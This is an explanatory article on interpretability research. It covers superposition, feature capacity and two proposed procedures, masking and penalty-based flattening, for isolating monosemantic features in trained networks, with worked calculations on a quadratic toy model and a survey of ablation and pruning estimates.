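# Isolating monosemantic features in trained neural networks by iterative ablation or regularisation

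## Features, shared neurons and the capacity a feature takes up

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number, its activation. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and they would like to be able to interpret each neuron separately. In image classifiers, they have found some neurons that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Many other neurons are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. In language models, monosemantic neurons seem to be rare. Chan cites an exercise in which OpenAI's GPT-4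 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activation. A neuron can fail that test for reasons other than mixing features, so the figure is a rough guide.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network piece by piece, because describing how one neuron feeds another is of little use when each represents several unrelated features. In 2022, a commenter proposed two procedures for separating these features in a trained network one at a time, using either a penalty or masking. Both rely on feature capacity, which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) use in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* to explain why training produces polysemantic neurons.

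### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with D neurons are a point in a D-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in that space. Feature i has an embedding vector w_i, and when the feature is present with strength x_i, it adds x_i times w_i to the layer's activations. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A single direction per feature is a working assumption, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists studied cases in which a quantity varies along a curve or a concept spans several dimensions.

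A layer with two neurons can be drawn as a plane, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If feature A points along the horizontal axis and feature B along the vertical axis, each neuron responds to one feature and both neurons are monosemantic. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both A and B, so both neurons are polysemantic. The features are still at right angles, however, and rotating them back makes the neurons monosemantic again without losing any information. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so if the layer represents five features, some of their directions must overlap, and no rotation will separate them. Reading the layer along A's direction then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present, which is called interference. Storing features along overlapping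 directions is called superposition, and a network typically does this because it has more features than dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense (present in most inputs), the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When they were sparse (absent from most inputs), it stored additional features, even though this caused interference between them.

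A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity favours storing two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently on with probability p. If the features point in opposite directions, the stored number is the first minus the second, and it can be read back with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The reading is wrong only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always reporting the other as off gives an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a factor of fifty.

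### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

Superposition is one of several proposed explanations for polysemantic neurons. Chan warns against treating "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as synonyms, since a method that removes one cause of polysemanticity may leave another untouched. He believes that superposition explains a substantial part of what researchers observe, but not all of it.

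Rotation is the simplest alternative to superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to several features. Rotating two perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and a change of coordinates separates them again. Real networks have some pressure against such rotations, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and this makes the neuron axes special. Training can still settle on a solution with low loss (the error that training reduces) that mixes features for no deep reason. Some computations also call for mixtures. For example, a small network can multiply x by y using the squares of x + y and x − y, and its neurons will then respond to both inputs even though the problem has exactly two dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles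 between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, and by the requirement that some decoder can still recover the features.

Features can also overlap because of accidents of initialisation, even in a layer with ample room for them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes how this happens. Training starts from random weights, so by chance some neuron correlates slightly better with a given feature than the others do. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the loss, amplifies this initial advantage. If training also favours sparse activations, a single neuron ends up representing the whole feature. Occasionally the same neuron has the initial advantage for two features, and it may end up representing both.

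*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, estimates how often this happens by counting pairs of features. With n features and m neurons, two given features begin with the same best neuron with probability 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m), or about five for a hundred features in a thousand neurons. Two colliding features interfere if they push the neuron in the same direction, and at least one loses its weight there, but they can coexist if they push in opposite directions. About half of the collisions therefore leave a polysemantic neuron. The group's experiments with a toy autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, followed this trend. Widening the layer is a poor remedy because collisions persist until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features.

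The result depends on the experiment's training data, in which every input contained exactly one feature. Two features that shared a neuron with opposite signs therefore never interfered with each other. A commenter under the report predicted that the effect would shrink, probably to zero, if features occurred together often enough. The authors agreed that co-occurrence matters but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. Neither side had measurements to support its claim.

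Some apparent mixing of concepts may be an artefact of measurement. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) highlights cases where the inputs that activate a language-model neuron express different concepts but share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would appear to mix rivers with finance.

### Capacity, or the fraction of a dimension

To say how much of a layer a feature takes up, one needs a measure that ignores rotations and registers overlaps. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

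C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the dot denotes the inner product of two vectors, which is zero when they stand at right angles, and the sum runs over all features including i itself. The numerator measures the size of the feature's own embedding. The denominator adds the overlaps with every other feature. If there are none, numerator and denominator are equal and C_i is 1: the feature has a dimension to itself. Overlaps push the value down, and a feature with a zero vector gets a capacity of 0 by convention.

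Two unit vectors that point in opposite directions have an inner product of −1. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have inner products of −1/2. The denominator is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and each capacity is 2/3. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is one for the pair and two for the triangle. Elhage and colleagues call this quantity dimensionality. When they trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at varying sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

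Capacity also distinguishes between the causes of mixing discussed earlier. Two orthogonal features each keep a capacity of 1 under any rotation, even if every neuron responds to both. Two features that share one neuron by accident, with opposite signs, each have a capacity of 1/2, even if other dimensions are unused. A capacity strictly between 0 and 1 therefore shows that a feature shares dimensions with other features, but does not by itself prove that the layer had too few dimensions.

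The capacities of the N features sum to at most D, the dimension of the space containing the feature vectors. The proof uses, for each feature i, the list of its inner products with all N features, w_i · w_1, w_i · w_2 and so on, scaled to length 1. The square of the list's i-th entry is C_i. Because the feature vectors have D dimensions, all N lists lie in one subspace of at most D dimensions. The i-th entry of any length-1 vector in that subspace is at most the length of the i-th unit coordinate vector's projection onto the subspace. The squares of these N projection lengths sum to the dimension of the subspace, so the capacities sum to at most D.

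An arrangement can fall short of the bound. Two unit vectors in a plane at 60 degrees have an inner product of 1/2, which gives each a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2. Scherlis and colleagues show that in every arrangement that reaches the bound, the features fall into mutually orthogonal blocks. Within a block, the vectors spread evenly over the available directions, and each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector. Block size matters for isolating a feature, because a feature overlaps with one other in a pair but with many in a large block.

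### Training as a budget problem

Total capacity is limited, and the loss increases when a feature gets less than its full capacity, so allocating capacity is a constrained optimisation problem. We can write the loss L as a function of the capacities C_1 to C_N by choosing everything else about the weights, such as the lengths of the vectors, to minimise the loss for those capacities. Otherwise, the derivative of the loss with respect to C_i would depend on what else is held fixed. Training then has to minimise L, with each C_i between 0 and 1 and their sum at most D.

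The marginal return of a feature is the fall in loss per unit of extra capacity, −dL/dC_i. If two shared features had different marginal returns, moving a little capacity from the one with the lower return to the one with the higher return would reduce the loss. At the optimum, all shared features must therefore have the same marginal return, which is the Lagrange multiplier λ of the budget constraint. A feature gets a capacity of 1 if its marginal return exceeds λ even at full capacity, and 0 if its marginal return is below λ even at zero capacity. The argument assumes only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each permitted allocation can be realised by some set of weights. Scherlis and colleagues prove the second assumption for their definition of capacity.

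Whether any features end up between zero capacity and a full dimension depends on the shape of the return curves. Suppose two features have equal marginal returns, in a model where the loss is a sum of one term per feature, and a small amount ε of capacity moves from the first to the second. The first-order effects cancel, leaving a change in loss of ½ε² times the sum of the two second derivatives of L. Under diminishing returns, where each extra unit of capacity is worth less than the last, the second derivatives are positive and a shift in either direction raises the loss, so the features stay shared. Under increasing returns, the second derivatives are negative, so the shift lowers the loss and each further shift lowers it more, until one feature has a full dimension or the other has no capacity. Constant returns are the borderline case, in which sharing neither raises nor lowers the loss.

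This explains a result that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, with ten networks at each setting. The second feature was not learned, shared the dimension or took it over entirely, and the outcome changed abruptly as the settings varied. On the budget account, features have a capacity of exactly 0 or exactly 1 because their whole return curve lies on one side of the threshold.

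### A model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues work the account out in a network simple enough to solve on paper. The inputs x_i are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is a single number,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where the importance weight v_i says how much feature i counts. The network has fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The loss is the squared difference between output and target.

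Averaged over the inputs, and with the best choice of constant, the loss has two parts:

(k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Here n_i is the squared length of w_i, and k is the kurtosis of the inputs, the average of x_i⁴. It is large when an input is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first part penalises giving a feature the wrong weight. The second penalises products x_i x_j that appear in the output but not in the target, which the paper describes as hallucinated correlations. A larger k puts more weight on the first part, so interference matters less by comparison.

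By the definition of capacity, the overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to n_i²/C_i − n_i². Substituting this gives the loss in terms of capacities and squared lengths alone:

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² − 2 Σ_i n_i² + 2 Σ_i n_i²/C_i

Capacity occurs only in the last sum, which has a separate term for each feature, so dL/dC_i = −2n_i²/C_i². Scherlis and colleagues use λ for both the budget multiplier and the ratio n_i/C_i. To avoid confusing the two, we write r for the ratio. The marginal return of a shared feature is then 2r², and since all shared features have the same marginal return at the optimum, they all have the same r.

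The best squared length for a given capacity is n_i = (k − 1)v_i / (k − 3 + 2/C_i). Dividing by C_i shows how the ratio moves as a feature gains capacity:

n_i/C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

This ratio equals (k − 1)v_i/2 at zero capacity and v_i at full capacity, where k is the kurtosis. If k is above 3, the ratio falls as C_i grows, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. If k is 3, the ratio is constant. If k is below 3, the ratio rises, and the D features with the largest importance weights each get a dimension while the rest get no capacity.

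For k above 3, setting the ratio equal to the common value r and solving for the capacity yields

C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · (v_i/r) − 2/(k − 3)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. A feature gets a full dimension when v_i is at least r, and nothing when (k − 1)v_i/2 is at most r. The value of r follows from the condition that the capacities add up to D. With six features in three dimensions, all with an importance weight of 1, and a kurtosis of 9, each capacity is 1/2 and r is 1.6, for a marginal return of 5.12. If the importance weights differ a little, the capacities differ as well, but the marginal returns of the shared features remain equal. The importance weight v_i and the marginal return are thus different things, and a ranking of features by one can say nothing about their ranking by the other.

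The solution depends on sparsity through kurtosis. If a feature is non-zero with probability p and is rescaled to keep its variance at 1, its kurtosis is that of the non-zero values divided by p. For values spread uniformly around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p). This equals the threshold of 3, which is also the kurtosis of the normal distribution, when p = 0.6, so features of this type that are active more than 60 per cent of the time never share neurons, while rarer ones may.

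The solution determines which allocation is optimal at each sparsity and importance. Scherlis and colleagues call a map of these optimal allocations a phase diagram, a term from physics. Their standard case has six features and three neurons. Five features have an importance weight of 1, and the sixth has a weight of V. The boundaries below follow from their formulas for uniformly distributed values.

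| Probability p that a feature is active | Kurtosis k | Sixth feature gets capacity 0 at or below V = | Sixth feature gets capacity 1 at or above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

At p = 0.6, the sixth feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as V passes 1. At V = 1, the return curves are flat and equal, so every allocation that uses all the available capacity is optimal, whether or not features share dimensions. As features become rarer, the range of V in which the sixth feature shares a dimension widens in both directions. The upper end of this range never exceeds 2.5, so in this model a feature 2.5 times as important as the others always has its own dimension, however sparse the data.

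Trained networks reproduced this map in outline, and so did variants in which ReLU or GeLU (a smoothed relative of ReLU) replaced the square. The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues differs in the details. It has to reconstruct every feature, whereas the quadratic network computes one number from them. Over a large part of the autoencoder's phase diagram, capacities stay near 1/2, probably because features settle into opposite pairs. The shared features of the quadratic model instead form one large block at the optimum. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder also shares features that are orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which the quadratic model rules out. Shi and colleagues therefore confine the kurtosis threshold of 3 to the loss and the independent inputs for which Scherlis and colleagues derived it. The equal-returns condition applies more widely, but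 it describes an optimum, which training may not reach.

### What capacity does not measure

Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition of capacity in an appendix. It stretches and rotates the embedding space until the feature vectors spread evenly over it, then takes the squared length of each vector. These alternative capacities always add up to the number of dimensions that the vectors span. The two unit vectors at 60 degrees have a capacity of 0.8 each under the first definition and 1 each under the second. The second answer is defensible because a linear readout can separate the two without error by using directions different from the feature vectors. The two definitions agree whenever the original capacities add up to D, as they do at the optimum of the quadratic model. Scherlis and colleagues are unsure whether the derivatives agree too, and they note that the alternative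 jumps more abruptly as the weights change. Any method that uses dL/dC_i has to choose one of the two definitions.

Neither definition measures how accurately a decoder can recover a feature. In the opposite pair, both features have a capacity of 1/2 at every level of sparsity. A linear decoder explains half of the variance of each, however rare they are, while the ReLU decoder explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99 per cent at p = 0.01. The triangle's features have a higher capacity, 2/3, but a worse failure. If the features are non-negative, a ReLU decoder recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone, but when all three occur with equal strength, their vectors cancel and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

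C_i depends only on the vectors that write features into a layer, so it doesn't measure whether the network uses a feature causally. A feature can have a whole dimension to itself in that layer even if no later layer reads it. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers have to remove or alter it and measure the effect on the output.

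## The two procedures and a run on four features

Both procedures come from comments under a 2022 forum post in which a co-author summarised the capacity paper. Features share dimensions when returns to capacity diminish, so the commenter asked whether the sharing would disappear if returns stopped diminishing. The commenter doubted that anyone could arrange this before training, because many features of real problems are bound to have diminishing returns. It might be possible afterwards, by fine-tuning a trained network (training it further) with a loss that makes returns non-diminishing for the particular features it has learned.

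Sachan, one of the paper's authors, agreed with the premise, but the group had no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions, so it wasn't obvious what to add to the loss. Sachan also expected that separating features might reduce performance, since the group's results suggested that sharing is optimal for sparse features of similar importance.

Scherlis and colleagues are more confident about the definition, and expect their formula for C_i to be valid for any layer of a multi-layer network. The two positions are compatible because the formula uses only the feature vectors, while the marginal return also depends on how the rest of the network affects the loss. The quadratic model has an exact formula for the marginal return. For other networks, the commenter suggested computing the return curves numerically. One way would be to shift a little capacity to a feature,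 retrain the remaining weights and measure the change in loss, but this requires knowing what the feature is.

The same difficulty came up when the commenter asked how to test the theory on large networks. A respondent said that the analysis should work layer by layer once the features are known, and that identifying them is the main challenge. The features are often obvious in a one-layer model with synthetic data, but it is much less clear which ones are "natural" in more complicated settings.

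The commenter offered the two procedures as a way around this. Each round needs only the feature that is currently "most problematic", so nobody has to list all the features first. An optimiser could search for that feature among, for example, weighted sums of image pixels. The respondent encouraged people to try this, but worried that the search would return a mixture of several features that uses capacity better than any real one. The commenter had no exact objective function for the search and supposed that handling one feature at a time would be too slow for anything but toy networks.

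A web search for the wording of the proposals finds only copies of this discussion, and no published run of either procedure as stated. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had the same goal but used a different method. It made toy networks more monosemantic by changing which minimum of the loss training finds. Jermyn had also worked on the capacity paper.

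### The steps of each procedure

The flattening procedure changes the loss but not the inputs. It takes a trained network, the training data and the loss function.

1. Given the current weights, search for the feature whose marginal return falls most steeply as its capacity grows.
2. If no feature has diminishing returns, stop.
3. Otherwise, add a penalty to the loss that flattens this feature's return curve.
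4. Train the network further on the new loss and go back to step 1.

The output is a network of the same size with new weights, in which no feature has diminishing returns. The proposal doesn't specify the form of the penalty or whether penalties from earlier rounds stay in the loss. The earlier penalties would probably have to stay, because otherwise a feature could regain its old return curve once the loop moved on, and the loop might never reach its stopping condition.

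The masking procedure changes the inputs and leaves the loss alone. It starts from the same materials.

1. Given the current weights, search for the least important feature, meaning the one with the smallest absolute value of dL/dC_i.
2. Mask this feature out of all the inputs.
3. Train the network further on the masked inputs.
4. Stop if every remaining feature now has a dimension to itself. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

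The loop outputs a network whose remaining features are separate, plus a list of the features the network can no longer use. The commenter pictured the return curves as a vertical stack, with the loop removing the lowest curve each time until the layer has exactly as many features as it can hold separately. That stopping condition is easy to check in a toy model but harder to check in a network with unknown features, because a search that finds one feature per round does not reveal how many are left.

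### Diminishing returns, not negative ones

The commenter described the target of the flattening procedure as the feature with the "most negative marginal returns to capacity". Taken literally, a negative marginal return means extra capacity raises the loss. The budget argument assumes this never happens, and in the quadratic model it cannot, since dL/dC_i = −2n_i²/C_i² is never positive. On this reading, the loop would stop before its first round.

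The phrase might instead refer to dL/dC_i, the marginal return with its sign reversed. This derivative is negative for every feature that would benefit from more capacity, so searching for the most negative value would select the features with the highest returns. The loop would also have no natural stopping point, because the derivative can stay negative even for a feature that has a full dimension.

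Reading the slope of the return curve as negative, so that returns diminish, fits the rest of the proposal. The commenter's first question was about making returns "non-diminishing", and flattening a curve only makes sense if it slopes. On this reading, step 1 is to find the feature for which the second derivative of the loss with respect to that feature's capacity is largest, and the loop ends when none of these second derivatives is positive.

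The masking procedure needs no such correction, because dL/dC_i is never positive and its absolute value is therefore the marginal return. The procedure searches for the feature that would gain least from a little more capacity.

### Masking by hand in the quadratic model

In the quadratic model, each input coordinate is a feature, so masking feature i means setting x_i to zero. Because the optimal capacities have an exact formula, we can work through the whole loop by hand. We calculated the example below from the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues. It has two neurons (D = 2), inputs with a kurtosis of 9 (uniform values that are non-zero a fifth of the time), and four features with importance weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

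We assume that retraining always reaches the optimum. We also keep the target unchanged, so the loss still includes the contribution of features that the network no longer has access to.

With a kurtosis of 9, the marginal return of feature i at capacity C_i is

2 · (8v_i / (6C_i + 2))²

For the first feature, this falls from 32 at zero capacity to 2 at full capacity. For the fourth, it falls from 5.12 to 0.32. The optimal capacity of a shared feature is

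C_i = 4v_i/(3r) − 1/3

where r is the ratio n_i/C_i that all shared features have in common. The four importance weights add up to 2.8 and the four capacities must add up to 2, so 4 · 2.8/(3r) − 4/3 = 2, which gives r = 1.12. The capacities are then 0.857, 0.619, 0.381 and 0.143, and all four features share dimensions.

All four features also have the same marginal return, 2r² or about 2.51, so the rule in step 1 doesn't determine which to mask. We mask the fourth, which has the lowest importance weight. The remaining weights add up to 2.4, and the same calculation gives r = 1.07. In the next round we mask the third feature, which leaves two features for two dimensions, and each feature has its own dimension.

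| Stage | r | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 | Capacity of feature 3 | Capacity of feature 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.12 | 0.857 | 0.619 | 0.381 | 0.143 | 2.60 |
| After masking feature 4 | 1.07 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.417 | masked | 2.77 |
| After masking feature 3 | none shared | 1 | 1 | masked | masked | 4.16 |

A network that always gave the best constant answer would have a loss of 17.28, the variance of the target. The trained network therefore explains 85 per cent of the variance at the start, 84 per cent after the first round and 76 per cent after the second.

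The first round raises the loss only slightly because the network represented the fourth feature poorly to begin with. At the optimum, each feature contributes (k − 1)v_i(v_i − n_i) to the loss, where k is the kurtosis. The fourth feature's contribution is 0.77 at the start. Masking raises it to 1.28, the loss from ignoring the feature. The other three features gain capacity and are subject to less interference, so their combined contribution falls by 0.34. The net increase in loss is 0.17.

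In the second round, the third feature's contribution to the loss rises from 0.75 to 2.88, while the contributions of the other two can fall by only 0.75 in total. The loss rises by 1.39, about eight times as much as in the first round.

Retraining lowers the loss modestly. If we mask the fourth feature and refit only the output constant, the loss is 2.81, compared with 2.77 after full retraining. In the second round, the figures are 4.35 and 4.16. Most of the benefit to the surviving features comes from masking, because a masked feature can't interfere with them.

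Full separation still requires retraining. After the first round, the directions of features 1 and 2 are about 78 degrees apart. Masking feature 3 without retraining would leave them at that angle, with capacities of 0.97 and 0.94, but retraining turns them to a right angle.

Stopping early would achieve little in this example. The first round raises the three remaining capacities by 0.04 to 0.06, and all three features still share dimensions. No feature becomes separate until the last round, when two do.

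Even then, the two neurons may not be monosemantic. Rotating the feature vectors leaves this network's output unchanged, so training does not favour aligning the two features with the two neurons. Giving each neuron one feature would still require a change of coordinates.

The choice of target also affects how the loss changes during the run. If we dropped the masked features from the target as well, the loss would fall from 2.60 to 1.49 and then to 0, but only because the network would be solving an easier problem.

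### At most D separate features

The example ends with two features because the layer has two dimensions. In general, a feature is fully separate when its capacity is 1, and the capacities in a layer sum to at most D. So at most D features can be fully separate at once, and if D are, every other feature has a capacity of 0. This holds for any loss, any data and any procedure that doesn't change the layer's width.

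Flattening has the same limit, although it never removes a feature from the inputs. Suppose the loss is a sum of one term per feature and the loop has reached its stopping condition, so that no feature has diminishing returns. The loss, including the penalties, is then a concave function of the capacities, so it curves downwards or runs straight in every direction. Over the permitted allocations, it reaches its lowest value at a corner, where every capacity is either 0 or 1. Since extra capacity never raises the loss, some optimal allocation gives D features one dimension each and the rest none.

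If the flattening procedure makes the return curves exactly flat and equal, the features are in the borderline case of constant returns, so flattening allows them to separate but doesn't force them to.

In the four-feature example, flattening could at best reach the same end state as masking. Any network that represents only features 1 and 2 has a loss of at least 4.16 on the original target, whichever procedure produced it. Other pairs are worse. Keeping only features 3 and 4, for instance, gives a loss of at least 13.12, so a penalty that favoured the wrong features would lead to a much higher loss.

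The two procedures do differ in deeper networks, because the limit of D applies to each layer separately. Masking a feature out of the inputs removes it from every layer, whereas a penalty on one layer's return curve leaves it in the inputs, so another layer or a connection that bypasses the flattened layer could still use it.

If a layer starts with N features, and N is more than D, masking takes N − D rounds. Elhage and colleagues' toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions would need 370 rounds and keep 7.5 per cent of its features. Features with zero capacity count towards N because masking another feature can give them capacity. Suppose we add a fifth feature with an importance weight of 0.27 to the example. Its capacity is 0 at first, but if we mask the fourth feature, r falls far enough for the fifth to receive a small share. The rule in step 1 prevents this by masking the fifth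 feature first, since its marginal return of 2.33 is below the 2.51 of the shared features. Masking it would not change the loss.

Separating the features increases the loss more when sharing worked well before. The final network in the example leaves 24 per cent of the target's variance unexplained at any level of sparsity, because that share belongs to the two masked features. The original network left 15 per cent unexplained at a kurtosis of 9. If each feature were active in only 1 per cent of inputs, the kurtosis would be 180 and the original network would leave just 0.9 per cent unexplained. Going from four shared features to two separate ones would then multiply the loss by about 27, compared with 1.6 in the run above.

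## Choosing which feature to treat next

Each round of either procedure needs a score that ranks features. The masking procedure uses the marginal return, but once training has reached an optimum, this is the same for all features that share dimensions, so it can't rank them.

### A tie among the shared features

The masking loop would first remove any features the network doesn't use. It would then reach a tie like the one in the four-feature example, where all four marginal returns are 2.51 although the importance weights range from 1 to 0.4.

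Real training stops near an optimum, not exactly at it, so measured returns would differ slightly, but the differences only show which features have slightly more or less capacity than they should. Suppose training leaves feature 1 of the example with 0.01 too much capacity and feature 4 with 0.01 too little. By our calculation, their marginal returns are then 2.47 and 2.62, so the rule masks feature 1, the most important of the four.

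### Curvature and removal cost

Two other scores can rank shared features. One is curvature, the second derivative of the loss with respect to a feature's capacity, and the flattening procedure already uses it. The other is the rise in loss when we remove a feature and re-optimise the rest.

The quadratic model gives a formula for the curvature. The derivative of the ratio r_i = n_i/C_i with respect to C_i is −(k − 3)r_i² / ((k − 1)v_i). Since dL/dC_i = −2r_i², differentiating once more gives

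d²L/dC_i² = 4(k − 3)r_i³ / ((k − 1)v_i)

At the optimum, all shared features have the same ratio r, so each feature's curvature is inversely proportional to its importance weight v_i. With k = 9 and r = 1.12, the curvature is 4.21 / v_i.

We have to find a new optimum for each candidate to measure how much its removal raises the loss. If we remove feature 3, for example, feature 1 gets a full dimension, and features 2 and 4 share the other one with r = 0.96. The loss on the original target is then 3.82, of which 2.88 comes from the missing feature. The loss was 2.60 before, so removing feature 3 raises it by 1.22.

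The table shows our calculations for all four features. In the last column, we refit only the output constant after masking the feature.

| Feature | Importance weight | Marginal return | Curvature | Removal cost | Rise in loss without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.51 | 4.21 | 6.14 | 7.37 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.26 | 3.85 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.51 | 10.54 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

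Feature 4 has the highest curvature and the lowest removal cost, so both procedures would start with it. Its curvature is high because its marginal return has fallen to 2.51 at a capacity of only 0.14, where its return curve is still steep. Skipping the retraining overstates the removal costs by 18 to 20 per cent but does not change their order.

### Where curvature and removal cost disagree

The two scores agree in this example because all four features are equally sparse. The derivation also works if the features have different kurtoses, and the scores can then lead to different choices of feature.

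Suppose features A and B share one dimension. Feature A has an importance weight of 1 and is active in 20 per cent of inputs, which gives a kurtosis of 9. Feature B has a weight of 1.2 and is active in 1 per cent of inputs, which gives a kurtosis of 180. At the optimum, the curvature is 20.4 for A and 22.4 for B, so the flattening procedure would start with B. Removing A would increase the loss by 3.9 and removing B would increase it by 254, so the masking procedure would start with A. The increase is larger for B because rescaling to unit variance makes B very large when it is active, and a network without B makes very large errors on those inputs.

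Curvature can also select a feature that doesn't share dimensions. If we add a third neuron and a feature with an importance weight of 3 to the four-feature example, the new feature gets its own dimension and has a curvature of 27, the highest of the five. An ignored feature can also have the highest curvature. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.27 and no capacity has a curvature of 14.0. The flattening procedure should therefore search only among features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1, and apply its stopping condition only to them. The original proposal doesn't include this restriction.

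### No general definition of capacity

Outside toy models, the curvature is hard to calculate because, as Sachan noted, capacity has no general definition. Scherlis and colleagues show that their C_i is the squared correlation between a feature and its readout along its own direction. This suggests a way to estimate a known feature's capacity from data, but the result holds for uncorrelated features, and features of real text or images often occur together.

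Even with an agreed definition, measuring a second derivative in C_i would mean retraining the network after each small change in a feature's capacity. The removal cost is defined without reference to capacity, so measuring it requires only a way to remove the feature and a loss to evaluate. Researchers who prune networks or look for the components behind a behaviour have been estimating similar quantities for decades.

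### Estimating the effect of a removal

The direct method is to ablate a component, replacing its activation with a fixed or unrelated value, and measure how much worse the network performs. The result depends on the replacement value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B with different replacement values, and the model's next-token accuracy fell from 60 per cent to between 18 and 51 per cent.

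Measuring every component this way takes a separate run for each, and large language models have millions of neurons. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a first-order estimate. If a neuron has activation a and M is some measure of the output, setting the neuron to zero changes M by approximately −a · ∂M/∂a. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives ∂M/∂a for every neuron. Attribution patching similarly estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another prompt, by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

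First-order estimates can fail to rank weights in a trained network, because every weight's gradient is zero at a minimum of the loss. They also fail to rank neurons if M is the average training loss. For a neuron that affects the output only through its outgoing weights, a · ∂L/∂a equals the sum of those weights, each multiplied by its own gradient. This sum averages to zero over the training data at a minimum, so all the neurons tie, much as shared features do under dL/dC_i. Researchers can avoid this by squaring each example's product before averaging, or by choosing another M, such as the probability of a particular answer.

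Second-order estimates use the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Optimal brain damage, a pruning method from 1989, estimates the increase in loss from setting weight w_i to zero as ½H_ii w_i². *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this ignores the off-diagonal entries of H, which describe how weights interact. Optimal brain surgeon, published a few years later, includes them. As *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) explains, it estimates the increase in loss from removing a weight while adjusting the others to compensate. Minimising the second-order estimate of the loss with w_i constrained to zero gives an increase of w_i² / (2[H⁻¹]_ii).

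Of these estimates, the one using the full Hessian is closest to how much a removal harms the model in the masking loop, which also retrains after each removal. The full Hessian is too large to compute for a modern language model, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. According to *Less is MoE* (2026), the pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda instead use a matrix of second moments of each layer's inputs.

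### Comparing estimates with measured effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested first-order estimates on sparse autoencoder units, which resemble features more closely than neurons do. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active units, called latents, out of many thousands. They used four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming a country's capital. They set one latent at a time to zero on prompts they had not used to select the latents, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the answer.

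The gradient estimate had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that changed the output, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues also fitted linear probes, which predict the output from how strongly a latent is active across prompts. The probes had the right sign for only 17 to 35 per cent of these ablations, which is worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They often predicted no change because they used only activity at the last position in the prompt, and many latents are active only at earlier positions.

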